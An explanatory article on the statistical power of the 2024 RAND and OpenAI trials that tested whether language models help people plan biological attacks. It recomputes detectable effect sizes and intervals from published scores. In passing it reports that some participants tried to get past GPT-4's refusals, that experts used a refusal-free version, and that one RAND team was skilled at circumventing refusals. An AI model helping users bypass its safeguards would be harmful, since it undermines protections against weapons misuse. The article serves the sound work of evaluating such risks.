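# Statistical power and null results in the 2024 biology uplift trials

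## What did the trials compare, and what is statistical power?

An uplift trial measures whether an AI model makes people better at a task. The organisers split participants at random into two groups, give one group the model, and compare the groups' scores. Two such trials appeared within a week of each other in January 2024, one from RAND, a US research institute that advises governments, and one from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Both tested whether a large language model, the technology that runs chatbots, helps people plan or research a biological attack. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant in either trial.

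By late 2023, governments were worried that AI models could help people make biological weapons. Researchers had gotten several models to share relevant information, and an executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies deploying the most advanced systems to test them for this kind of misuse. But the public evidence consisted mostly of individual examples of troubling prompts and answers, which cannot show how much difference a model makes. The trials were an attempt to measure that difference.

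A result of "no significant difference" is more reassuring if the trial was able to detect even small differences. A trial's statistical power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true effect of a stated size exists.

### Uplift and the internet-only arm

Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance from having an AI model in addition to existing resources. A model that produces alarming text provides no uplift if anyone could have found the same text with a search engine. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) made comparison with existing resources a principle of the trial's design, because earlier tests had established that models could share dangerous information but left open whether they made it any more accessible than the internet already does. Answering that question requires an internet-only arm,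 a control group that may use the internet but no language model. It also requires assigning participants at random, so that only chance determines which group gets the more capable people.

Other writers use "uplift" more loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, collects some conflicting usages. One RAND paper uses the word for any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK AI Safety Institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks, and OpenAI has sometimes used it for the change in a model's own performance between versions. The word also implies an improvement, but a treatment's effect can be negative, and RAND's estimate was below zero.

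*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that participants in the internet-only control arm may get AI help without seeking it, because search engines increasingly build AI into their results. If the model helps at all, AI use in the control arm shrinks the measured difference between the arms. OpenAI threatened to disqualify any control participant who used generative AI, including through search integrations, and a proctor watched the experts' screens.

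### The two trials

RAND's trial came first. RAND publicized it on 25 January in *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), an issue of its newsletter, and Mouton, Lucas and Guest give the full account in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*. Researchers worked in three-person teams, or cells, role-playing malicious non-state actors. Of the twelve cells in the main comparison, four had only the internet and eight also had one of two unnamed language models. Each cell wrote one attack plan over seven weeks, so its three members count as one data point. Four experts scored the plans' biological feasibility from 1 to 9, and four others scored their operational feasibility on the same scale. RAND's viability score is the geometric mean of the two scores (the square root of their product). Plans from cells with a model scored 0.22 points lower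 on average than plans from internet-only cells, with a p-value of 0.64.

OpenAI published its results on 31 January. It recruited 50 biology experts with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage from ideation to release. Graders scored accuracy, completeness and innovation on 1–10 scales, and OpenAI also recorded the time taken and how hard participants found the tasks. With GPT-4, mean accuracy was 0.88 points higher among experts and 0.25 points higher among students. None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. OpenAI described the result as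 "at most a mild uplift".

### From a difference in scores to a p-value

Suppose a library wants to know whether a chatbot helps people research local history. It recruits 64 volunteers and randomly assigns 32 to use only the internet and 32 to use the internet and the chatbot. A historian marks each volunteer's report out of 100 without knowing who had the chatbot. The internet-only group averages 50 and the chatbot group averages 56.

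The six-point gap could be due to the chatbot or to chance, because the volunteers' scores vary a good deal within each arm. The standard deviation measures that spread. If it is 20 points in both arms and the scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of them lie within 20 points of their group's average. With that much variation, one arm could easily come out ahead by luck.

The standard error measures how much luck to expect. It is the typical distance between the difference a trial observes and the true effect, over many imagined repetitions with fresh volunteers. Averaging n scores divides their variance (the square of the standard deviation) by n, and the variances of two independent averages add up when one is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is therefore σ²/n₁ + σ²/n₂, where σ is the standard deviation and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Its square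 root is the standard error:

standard error = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

For the library this is 20 × √(1/32 + 1/32), which is exactly 5 points.

The observed gap of 6 points is 1.2 standard errors from zero. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that far from zero if the chatbot had no effect and all the other assumptions of the calculation held. On a bell curve, 23% of draws fall at least 1.2 standard errors from the centre in either direction, so p = 0.23. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is at or below 0.05. That requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points here, so the library's gap is not significant.

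A non-significant result is one whose p-value is above the chosen cut-off. It does not by itself show that there is no effect, or even that the effect is small. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) lists both interpretations among 25 common errors and notes that random noise can hide even a large effect in a small study. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of 55 studies, found such misunderstandings widespread even among people with advanced statistical training.

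A confidence interval is more informative. It is the range of effect sizes that the data do not reject at a stated level, and at the 95% level it extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The library's interval is 6 ± 9.8, or −3.8 to 15.8 points, so the chatbot may do slight harm or may add 15 points, which would be a large improvement for a reference desk. Greenland and colleagues caution that 95% is how often intervals built this way contain the true effect when the method is validly applied, not the probability that this particular interval contains it.

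All of this assumed a two-sided test, in which a gap in either direction counts against "no effect". A one-sided test counts only gaps in one chosen direction. If the library only wants to know whether the chatbot helps, it can put the whole 5% on that side, and the cut-off falls from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645, or 8.2 points. The p-value halves to about 0.115. Greenland and colleagues consider this legitimate when the practical question is one-sided, as it seems to be for a safety evaluator asking whether a model helps attackers. OpenAI used one-sided tests, while RAND's published figures are consistent with two-sided ones, so the two sets of p-values shouldn't be compared directly.

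### False positives, false negatives and power

The library's trial can go wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the chatbot is useless, and a false negative is a non-significant result when the chatbot works. The cut-off of 0.05 limits false positives to 5% of trials of useless chatbots, but it does not limit false negatives to any particular rate. The false negative rate also depends on how large the true effect is, how much people vary and how many take part.

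Researchers conventionally guard mainly against false positives, to keep nonexistent effects out of the scientific literature. That convention may not suit a safety test. OpenAI argued that false negatives may do far more harm than false positives when the aim is to notice a dangerous model in time. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) had already observed in *The Abuse of Power* that in public health and regulation, missing a real difference is often worse than reporting a false one.

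Power is one minus the false-negative rate, for a true effect of a given size. Say the chatbot really adds 10 points. Over many repetitions the observed gaps would then cluster around 10, with a standard error of 5, and a gap needs to reach 9.8 to be significant. Slightly more than half of them would. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About Statistical Power* gives the formula for two groups of equal size:

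power = Φ( difference × √N / 2σ − 1.96 )

Here N is the total number of participants and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For the library's trial of 64 people, the formula gives Φ(10 × 8/40 − 1.96) = Φ(0.04), or about a 52% chance of detecting the assumed effect.

Power changes quickly with the size of the true effect and with the number of participants:

| True effect (points) | Power with 32 per arm | Power with 128 per arm |
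|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 52% |
| 7 | 29% | 80% |
| 10 | 52% | 98% |
| 14 | 80% | over 99% |

When power is low, significant results also tend to overstate the size of the effect. The smaller trial reaches significance only if it observes a gap of at least 9.8 points in either direction. If the true effect is 5 points, this happens 17% of the time, and every significant estimate is at least about twice the size of the true effect.

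### The minimum detectable effect

The same calculation can be run in reverse to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest true effect that a trial would find significant with a stated power, usually 80%. J-PAL's *Power calculations*, a guide from a research centre that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, treats 80% power and a 5% cut-off as the standard settings.

The derivation takes two steps. To be significant, the observed gap must lie at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For 80% of repeated trials to clear that line, the true effect must sit some way above it, and since 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its centre, the extra distance is 0.84 standard errors. Adding the two distances and writing out the standard error gives

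minimum detectable effect = (z for the cut-off + z for the power) × σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

where each z is a distance measured in standard errors. With the usual settings the bracket is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80, and the library's minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × 5 = 14 points. J-PAL prints the last factor as √(1/(P(1−P)N)), where P is the share of participants who get the treatment. It is the same quantity, as substituting n₁ = PN and n₂ = (1−P)N confirms.

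The formula is an approximation because it treats the standard deviation as known. When researchers estimate it from the same data, they should replace the bell curve with the t-distribution, which has fatter tails. *Some Practical Guidelines for Effective Sample Size Determination* (Lenth, 2001) plans a blood-pressure trial to detect a 15-point difference with a standard deviation of 20, a one-sided 5% test and 80% power. Lenth's software gives 23 people per group and the formula above gives 22, which is close enough. The approximation is worse for a sample as small as RAND's, which had a dozen cells. With a dozen data points in two groups, the two-sided cut-off rises from 1.96 to 2.23 standard errors.

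To halve the minimum detectable effect from 14 points to 7, the library must halve its standard error. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of participants, so this takes four times as many people, 128 per arm instead of 32. An uneven split would raise the minimum detectable effect, from 14 to about 16 points if the library gave 48 of its 64 volunteers the chatbot and left 16 with the internet only.

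Imperfect compliance also reduces power. If a quarter of the internet-only arm secretly used a chatbot, the gap between the arms would be only three quarters of the chatbot's benefit to its users, and that benefit would have to be nearly 19 points for the trial to have 80% power.

A stricter significance cut-off also raises the minimum detectable effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends 0.005 for novel claims about what AI causes, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. For the library, that cut-off would raise the minimum detectable effect from 14 points to 18, and getting back to 14 would take about 70% more participants. The recommendation makes sense for a company claiming that its product raises productivity, but it seems backwards to me for a test meant to catch a hazard, because it reduces false alarms by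 making the test more likely to miss a real hazard.

Researchers often quote a standardised effect, which is the difference between group means divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The library's 14 points become 14/20 = 0.7. Researchers can then compare trials that use different scales. By a widely used convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lenth objects to using those labels as targets, because an engineer who plans to detect a "medium" effect calculates the same sample size for a precision measuring machine as for a school ruler, although the ruler can detect only much larger differences in size. Whether 0.7 is a lot depends on how much better a report is when it scores 14 points higher.

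### Why power at the observed effect is useless

A trial's "observed power" is its power to detect the effect it observed. Hoenig and Heisey showed that this is only the p-value in another form, and Lenth compares it to judging a car by whether it reached the top of the hill. For a given test, each p-value corresponds to exactly one value of observed power. Because p = 0.05 corresponds to about 50%, a non-significant result in a test like the library's always comes with low observed power. For the library, where the observed effect was 6 points, it is 22%.

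Using observed power as evidence leads to a contradiction, which Hoenig and Heisey call the "power approach paradox". A second library might also observe a 6-point gap with 32 people per arm, but have volunteers who vary more, with a standard deviation of 30. Its p-value would be 0.42 and its observed power 13%. If a null result means more when power is high, the first library has better evidence that chatbots do nothing, because its observed power is higher. But its p-value is also lower, which means it has stronger evidence that they do something.

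Observed power is also very noisy. The World Bank's *Why ex-post power using estimated effect sizes is bad* describes 10,000 simulated trials, each with 800 participants and a true power of about 81%. Among the trials that missed significance, average observed power was only 30%, so their organisers would have wrongly concluded that the design was underpowered. Gelman's *Don't calculate post-hoc power using observed estimate of effect size* (2018) objected for the same reason to a proposal that surgical studies should routinely report observed power.

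Power can still be calculated after a trial has ended, as long as the effect size doesn't come from the trial's own result. The blog post *Yes, it makes sense to do design analysis (“power calculations”)* (2017) defends later calculations that take the effect size from outside knowledge, such as the smallest improvement that would matter in practice. The minimum detectable effect meets this condition because it depends on the standard error and not on the observed gap, and the World Bank post accepts it for that reason.

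The minimum detectable effect measures the trial's sensitivity and does not limit how large the true effect could be. The library's trial had 85% power to detect a 15-point effect and found no significant difference, yet 15 lies inside its confidence interval, so an effect of that size cannot be ruled out. In an example from Hoenig and Heisey, the same is true of an effect that the test had a 97% chance of detecting. Conversely, if the chatbot arm had scored 2 points below the internet-only arm, the interval would have been −11.8 to 7.8, which excludes a 10-point benefit even though the minimum detectable effect would still have been 14 points. Judging which effects remain plausible after the trial requires the confidence interval or an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits fixed beforehand.

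## How large an effect could RAND's twelve cells detect?

RAND's trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if having a language model changed the average viability score of a plan by about 1.4 to 1.7 points. That is about half the 3.1-point gap between the best and worst of the twelve plans in the main comparison. The trial was insensitive because it had few data points and the teams varied a great deal.

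### Why the sample size is 12

Mouton and colleagues organised 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, into 15 cells of three. The main comparison used the twelve "red" cells, each meant to combine a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone used to working with language models. RAND wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, and gave each scenario to three red cells: one with only the internet, one that also had a model called LLM A, and one that also had LLM B. Each member could spend up to 80 hours on their cell's plan. The other three cells, two "crimson" and one "black", also had a model but had different mixes of experience.

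Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò (2018), in *What exactly is ‘N’ in cell culture and animal experiments?*, give the rule of thumb that "sample size is where you randomise". A unit counts as a separate data point only if the experimenter assigns it independently, treats it independently and keeps it from influencing the other units. Members of a RAND cell fail all three conditions, since they got the same access together and wrote one plan between them. Reynolds (2026), in *Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments*, gives an example in which all four mice in one cage get drug A and all four in another get drug B, so the sample size is two, not eight.

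Medical trials that randomise whole groups, such as clinics or households, use a formula that gives the same answer. They divide the number of people by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of people per group and ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the outcomes within a group are. The three people in each red cell share a single score, so the ICC is 1 and the design effect is 3. The 36 people in the red cells therefore provide as much information as 12 independent people. Twelve groups is few even for a trial of this kind. *Statistical analysis of publicly funded cluster randomised controlled trials*, a review of 86 such trials funded by Britain's National Institute for Health Research, found a median of 44 groups and a minimum of 7.

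Counting people instead of cells would make RAND's result look more reassuring than it is. If an analyst gave each of the 36 people their plan's score and treated the scores as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of having a model would run from −0.7 to +0.3 points. That would seem to rule out any uplift of more than a third of a point, but the correct interval is about twice as wide. Lazic and colleagues call this mistake pseudoreplication and warn mainly about false positives, though it also gives false reassurance when a trial finds no difference.

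At least one review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), counts people instead of cells. It lists RAND's sample size as 45 and describes OpenAI's 100 as more than twice as large. OpenAI's participants worked alone, so each of them is a data point, and the comparison should be 100 to 12, before OpenAI split its participants into experts and students. The 45 also includes the nine people in the crimson and black cells.

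More adjudicators would not have raised the sample size either. Eight experts graded each plan, but their grades are repeated measurements of the same plan. RAND averaged the grades for biological and operational feasibility separately, then took the geometric mean of the two averages. The internet-only plan for scenario 1, for example, averaged 3.75 for biological feasibility and 2.75 for operational feasibility, which gave a combined score of 3.21. The grades also weren't independent, because the adjudicators explained their highest and lowest scores to one another at a two-day meeting before submitting final ones.

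Extra graders make each plan's score more precise, but they reduce only the variation that comes from grading. RAND did not publish the individual grades needed to estimate how large that variation is. If grading accounted for a quarter of the variance, perfect grading would lower the minimum detectable effect by 13%, while doubling the number of cells would lower it by about 30%.

### The twelve scores

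Mouton and colleagues printed the viability score of every plan, which makes it possible to redo their analysis by hand:

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight plans from cells with a model average 3.30, which is 0.22 below the internet-only average. Their standard deviation is 0.99, compared with 0.58 for the four internet-only plans. Because the two spreads look different, the natural test is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that the groups vary equally. Each arm contributes its own variance to the standard error:

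standard error = √(0.58²/4 + 0.99²/8) = √(0.085 + 0.124) = 0.46

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a t-value of −0.49, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.64. Both match the values RAND published. RAND didn't name its test in the report, but it almost certainly used Welch's t-test, because a t-test that assumes equal spreads would give a t-value of −0.41 and a p-value of 0.69.

RAND published no confidence intervals, but one can be calculated from the same numbers. With so few cells, the two-sided cut-off under Welch's method is 2.24 standard errors instead of 1.96, or 2.24 × 0.46 = 1.03 points. The 95% interval is therefore −0.22 ± 1.03, or about −1.25 to +0.80. The data are compatible with models lowering the average plan's score by more than a point or raising it from 3.5 to 4.3.

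The upper limit is well below the minimum detectable effect of 1.4 to 1.7 points because the estimate happened to fall below zero. RAND did not set an equivalence margin, which is needed to judge from the data whether any benefit is negligible.

A t-test also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, and twelve scores are too few to verify that. A permutation test avoids the assumption. If the models made no difference, each of the three plans in a scenario was equally likely to be the internet-only one. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to pick one plan per scenario as the internet-only plan. In 53 of them, the gap between the arms is at least as large as the one RAND observed, so p = 53/81, or 0.65.

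The same method gives intervals for RAND's other comparisons:

| Difference from internet only | Estimate | RAND's p-value | 95% interval (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viability, both models | −0.22 | 0.64 | −1.25 to +0.80 |
| Viability, LLM A | +0.12 | 0.87 | −1.8 to +2.0 |
| Viability, LLM B | −0.56 | 0.25 | −1.6 to +0.5 |
| Biological feasibility, both models | −0.75 | 0.37 | −2.6 to +1.1 |
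| Operational feasibility, both models | +0.31 | 0.41 | −0.5 to +1.1 |
| Operational feasibility, LLM A | +0.88 | 0.14 | −0.5 to +2.3 |

I think the row for LLM A's viability scores matters most for safety, because the combined estimate averages the effects of two models, and a malicious group would presumably choose the more useful one. For LLM A alone, the trial compared four plans with four plans, and the result is compatible with an uplift of two points. That would raise the average plan from 3.5 to 5.5, which on RAND's scale means going from significant or multiple flaws to only modest or minor ones.

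LLM A's cells also scored 0.88 points higher on operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues say this may be random variation, and because it is the most favourable of several comparisons, luck probably inflated it. The interval is too wide to support a firm conclusion either way.

RAND could also have compared cells within each scenario. In this kind of design, which Reynolds calls blocking, the experimenter groups similar units and randomises within each group so that differences between groups don't obscure the treatment's effect. The scenarios did differ in difficulty, with adjudicators generally considering scenario 1 the hardest biologically and scenario 2 the easiest.

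Subtracting the internet-only score from the average of the two model scores gives −0.78, −0.15, −0.76 and +0.81 for the four scenarios. The average is still −0.22, and its standard error falls to 0.37. But with only four numbers, the cut-off rises to 3.18 standard errors, and the interval becomes −1.4 to +1.0. An analysis of variance that keeps all twelve scores and adjusts for scenario gives an interval of −1.3 to +0.9. In each analysis, the uncertainty is about a point in either direction.

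### What "approximately 1.0" means

Mouton and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusions that their small sample may explain the lack of significance. They add that the sample could have detected a change in viability of "approximately 1.0" points. They don't say how they calculated this or what power they assumed, and they mention no power calculation from before the trial anywhere in the report.

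The number matches the significance cut-off of 1.03 points, the smallest *observed* difference that would have been significant. Lakens calls this the "minimal statistically detectable effect" in *Sample Size Justification*. It is easy to confuse with the minimum detectable effect, which refers to the true effect. If having a model really added 1.03 points, about half of repeated trials would observe a smaller difference and miss the effect.

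As a rule of thumb, the cut-off for statistical significance is about 70% of the minimum detectable effect, according to *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant*, a guide from MDRC, a US organisation that evaluates social programmes. Dividing the cut-off of 1.03 points by 0.7 gives a minimum detectable effect of roughly 1.5 points.

A more exact answer depends on how much plans vary in each arm. If the internet-only cells really do vary less than the others, as the Welch calculation supposes, the minimum detectable effect is 1.4 points. If the true spread is the same in both arms, the best estimate of it is 0.89, the standard error rises to 0.55, and the minimum detectable effect is 1.7 points. There is no good way to choose between these assumptions, because the internet-only spread comes from just four plans. The following table gives the approximate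 power under each:

| True effect (viability points) | Power if the spreads differ as observed | Power if the spreads are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 13% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 84% | 70% |
| 2.0 | 97% | 91% |

These figures are very uncertain because they depend on a standard deviation estimated from only a dozen cells. Under the equal-spread assumption, the 95% interval for that standard deviation runs from 0.62 to 1.56, which would put the minimum detectable effect anywhere from 1.2 to 3.0 points.

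Effects of 1.4 and 1.7 points are about 1.6 and 1.9 standard deviations, and 0.8 is already considered large by convention. RAND's trial had roughly a one in four chance of detecting a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations. According to Lakens, effects of around 0.7 standard deviations include the finding that people become aggressive when provoked. If a study can reject only effects that large, researchers may learn from it just what they would already have noticed.

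A one-sided test would have lowered the minimum detectable effect to between 1.2 and 1.5 points. Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, recommends such tests for evaluations that inform decisions about a programme.

RAND gave two thirds of its red cells a model, which let it test two models against one set of internet-only cells. Bloom's formula implies that this uneven split raises the minimum detectable effect by only 6% compared with an even split. Bloom reports that the evaluators of a large American job-training experiment chose the same two-to-one ratio because programme staff wanted few people in the control group.

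The "approximately 1.0" is still useful if readers know that it is the significance cut-off. *The Benefits of Reporting Critical-Effect-Size Values* recommends publishing this cut-off for studies that, like RAND's trial, found nothing significant and had no power analysis beforehand. But "could have detected" suggests that the trial would probably have detected a one-point uplift, when the odds were no better than even.

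### How many cells would it take to detect 0.22 points?

RAND also states that detecting a difference of 0.22 points, the one it observed, would require a sample ten times larger. That estimate appears too low and is hard to reconcile with RAND's first statement about power. The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many cells would reduce it from 1.0 to about 0.32 points, which is still more than 0.22.

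The required number follows from the standard error. For a 50% chance of a significant result, a true effect of 0.22 must equal 1.96 standard errors, so the standard error would have to fall from 0.457 to 0.114. That is a factor of four, which takes about 16 times as many cells. For 80% power the effect must equal 2.80 standard errors, and the same calculation gives about 33 times as many:

| Number of cells | People | Chance of detecting a 0.22-point effect |
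|---|---|---|
| 120 (tenfold) | 360 | 34% |
| about 195 (16-fold) | about 580 | 50% |
| about 400 (33-fold) | about 1,200 | 80% |

Mouton and colleagues don't explain the tenfold figure, and it may be only an order-of-magnitude estimate. For 50% power, either a one-sided test or a two-sided test that compares cells within scenarios would need about 11 times as many cells. For 80% power, even a one-sided test within scenarios would need about 17 times as many.

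An uplift of half a point would be a more natural target than 0.22 points, which is just the difference this trial happened to observe, and was a decrease. Detecting half a point with 80% power would take roughly 80 to 110 cells. In RAND's format, three people work up to 80 hours each to produce a single data point, so each cell takes up to 240 hours before any grading, and a hundred cells could take 24,000 hours.

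### Differences between teams

The other way to improve the trial would be to reduce the variation between cells. Mouton and colleagues concluded that differences in the teams' backgrounds, skills and approach probably mattered much more than access to a model. The main evidence comes from the crimson and black cells, which all worked on scenario 3.

The two crimson cells had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. They scored 2.12 with LLM A, the third-lowest of the 15 plans, and 1.25 with LLM B, the lowest. Members of the black cell knew a lot about language models, including how to get around refusals, but lacked biological or operational experience. Their plan, made with LLM B, scored 5.24, the highest. So three teams with the same scenario and the same model scored 1.25, 3.24 and 5.24, a range of about four points.

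The black cell's score should be treated with some caution. RAND added this cell partway through, after the red cells struggled to get useful help from the models, and it started and finished later than the others. Only four experts graded its plan, and they skipped the formal adjudication process, in which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point would leave the black cell at about 4.7, still about 3.5 points above the crimson cell that used the same model.

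The model doesn't seem to explain the black cell's success. After reviewing the chat logs and talking with the team, Mouton and colleagues concluded that the cell's skill with models had not influenced its performance. They credited its biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. This supports their view that the people mattered more than the model, although that view rests on three cells that RAND chose for their unusual backgrounds.

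RAND's data show clearly that red cells varied a lot, but not that having a model made little difference by comparison. The standard deviation between cells was about 0.9 points, and the estimated effect of having a model was only 0.22. But the confidence interval for that effect reaches 0.8 points in one direction and 1.25 in the other, so the true effect could be as large as a typical difference between cells.

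Adding the three extra cells to the analysis would change the estimated effect to −0.34. The interval would widen slightly, to between −1.4 and +0.7, because the new scores are so far apart. The comparison would also be unfair, since no crimson or black cell worked with the internet alone.

The internet-only arm had only four cells, so one unusual cell could change the result. Of the 15 cells, only the internet-only cell for scenario 4 spent the first page of its plan disputing the scenario's premise, and it received the lowest score in its arm. Mouton and colleagues suspected it had underperformed. If it had scored one point lower, the estimated effect of having a model would have changed from −0.22 to +0.03. If it had matched the average of the other three internet-only cells, the estimate would have been −0.40.

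The minimum detectable effect is proportional to the standard deviation, so halving the standard deviation between cells would reduce it as much as quadrupling the number of cells. Mouton and colleagues suggest standardising the teams' skills, giving every cell the same background information and supplying initial ideas for the plans. They also observed that some cells had less ambitious aims than others because the cells disagreed about what was achievable, which more specific guidance could prevent. However, real attackers are not standardised, and a trial restricted to one kind of team would measure uplift only for that kind. In the same report, Mouton and colleagues argue for a diverse set of red teams because threats are diverse.

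## How large an effect could OpenAI's 100 participants detect?

OpenAI's trial was about twice as sensitive as RAND's, but it would still have missed most effects that weren't large. The expert and student cohorts each had 25 people per arm. A comparison of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.8 standard deviations on a two-sided test, or 0.7 on the one-sided test that OpenAI used. With RAND's twelve cells, the effect had to be 1.6 to 1.9 standard deviations for the same chance of detection. These figures assume a single test at the usual 0.05 cut-off. OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter cut-off when a trial has many tests, so its trial was less sensitive than calculated here.

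### Why 100 participants make two trials of 50

Participants had up to five hours to do the five tasks, in random order. Gryphon Scientific, the consultancy that had also supplied some of RAND's participants, wrote the tasks and a scoring guide for each. One of its experts scored every answer for accuracy, completeness and innovation without being told whether the participant had used GPT-4. A second expert confirmed the scores, and an automated grader also checked them.

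OpenAI found that GPT-4 raised completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, in addition to accuracy gains of 0.88 and 0.25. Some of the gain in completeness may reflect writing habits, because language models produce long answers, while people using a search engine don't always write down every detail they find. Innovation scores were low throughout. OpenAI found no evidence that GPT-4 saved time, and no significant difference in how hard participants found the tasks.

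OpenAI's experts and students used different versions of GPT-4. Only the experts had the version that didn't refuse, and the students spent a good deal of time trying to get past the standard version's refusals. A text search by OpenAI found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of student conversations and 1% of expert ones. The study therefore gives separate results for a model without safeguards and a model with them, each based on 50 people. Later literature tends to treat it as one experiment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, cites it as an evaluation of 100 participants with a non-significant uplift.

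Combining the cohorts would give 50 people per arm and lower the minimum detectable effect to 0.57 standard deviations, but the result would be an average of two different effects. If GPT-4 raised experts' scores by 0.8 standard deviations and did nothing for students, the average effect would be 0.4. A two-sided test on everyone would detect that only about half the time, compared with 79% for a test on the experts alone.

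Pooling the students with the experts improves the chance of detecting an effect only if the students gain enough. If scores vary equally in both cohorts, doubling the sample divides the standard error by √2, so the average effect must stay above 71% of the experts' effect. This requires the students to gain at least 41% as much as the experts. In OpenAI's data they gained 50% as much on completeness, which meets this threshold, but only 28% as much on accuracy.

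The trial was even less able to show whether GPT-4 helped experts more than students. Testing this means comparing two differences, each with its own error, which raises the minimum detectable effect to 1.1 standard deviations. The larger gain among experts could easily be due to chance. OpenAI had another reason not to draw strong conclusions from comparing the cohorts, because the students were more educated and experienced than it had expected, with a median age of 25.

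### The minimum detectable effect before correction

OpenAI published no minimum detectable effect, but the group sizes are enough to calculate one in standard deviations. The standard error for one cohort is

σ × √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.283σ

Multiplying by 2.80 gives 0.79σ, and using the t-distribution instead of the bell curve raises this slightly, to 0.81σ. For a one-sided test the multiplier is 2.49 and the result is 0.71σ. The same method gives the other comparisons:

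| Comparison | Minimum detectable effect, two-sided (recomputed) | One-sided (recomputed) |
|---|---|---|
| One cohort, 25 per arm | 0.81 SD | 0.71 SD |
| Both cohorts combined, 50 per arm | 0.57 SD | 0.50 SD |
| Experts' uplift minus students' uplift | 1.13 SD | 1.00 SD |

Power falls quickly below those sizes. The next table uses the conventional small, medium and large effects:

| True effect | One cohort, two-sided | One cohort, one-sided | Both cohorts, one-sided |
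|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 SD | 11% | 17% | 26% |
| 0.5 SD | 41% | 54% | 80% |
| 0.8 SD | 79% | 87% | 99% |

OpenAI listed statistical power among the trial's limitations and wrote that the number of participants allowed "only very large effect sizes to be detected". Before the correction, "large" would be a fairer description than "very large", but a one-sided test still had little better than even odds of detecting a medium-sized benefit to experts.

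Readers would have learned more from a minimum detectable effect than from the adjective. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a study of whether talking to chatbots shifts people's values, recruited 50 people per condition and reports a minimum detectable effect beside every null result. OpenAI could have reported one too, and could have calculated it before recruiting anyone.

OpenAI would have needed about 50 experts per arm, twice as many as it had, for 80% power to detect a medium effect with a one-sided test. Detecting a small effect with the same power would have required about 310 per arm. OpenAI planned to use the trial's data to choose the sample size for later versions, though cost and the danger of spreading sensitive information limited how many people it could recruit.

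A trial can gain power without adding participants if other measurements of them explain some of the variation in the outcome. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study of how well chatbots change people's minds, aimed for 90% power to detect an effect of only 0.15 standard deviations, which would normally take about 930 people per arm. It planned for 500 per arm, on the assumption that such measurements would explain half of the variation. If OpenAI had given everyone a test task before handing out GPT-4, and those scores had explained half the variation in the later ones, the minimum detectable effect for one cohort would have dropped from 0.81 to about 0.57 standard deviations, the same improvement as doubling the cohort.

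Using the model was also optional, and OpenAI reports that some people in the GPT-4 arms never used it. OpenAI defends this as realistic because an attacker might also overlook a useful tool. The trial therefore measured the effect of having access to GPT-4, which is smaller than the effect of using it if the model helps. If a tenth of a GPT-4 arm had never used the model, using it would have had to raise scores by 0.9 standard deviations for the two-sided test to have 80% power.

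### What this means in points

Converting these figures into points on the 10-point scale requires the standard deviation of the scores. OpenAI's text gives averages without standard deviations, but readers can calculate an upper limit for it from a footnote. In that footnote, OpenAI says that if it had tested only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple tests, "this difference would be statistically significant".

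The footnote doesn't specify which difference it refers to. If it refers to the experts' difference of 0.88 points, then 0.88 must be at least 1.68 standard errors, the one-sided cut-off for 50 people. The standard error is therefore at most 0.52 points, and dividing by 0.283 gives a standard deviation of at most 1.9 points. The minimum detectable effect for experts' average accuracy is then at most 1.3 points on a one-sided test, or 1.5 on a two-sided test.

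If the footnote refers to both cohorts combined, the average uplift is 0.57 points and the standard deviation is at most 1.7. The one-sided minimum detectable effect for a single cohort would then be at most 1.2 points, so the ambiguity makes little difference.

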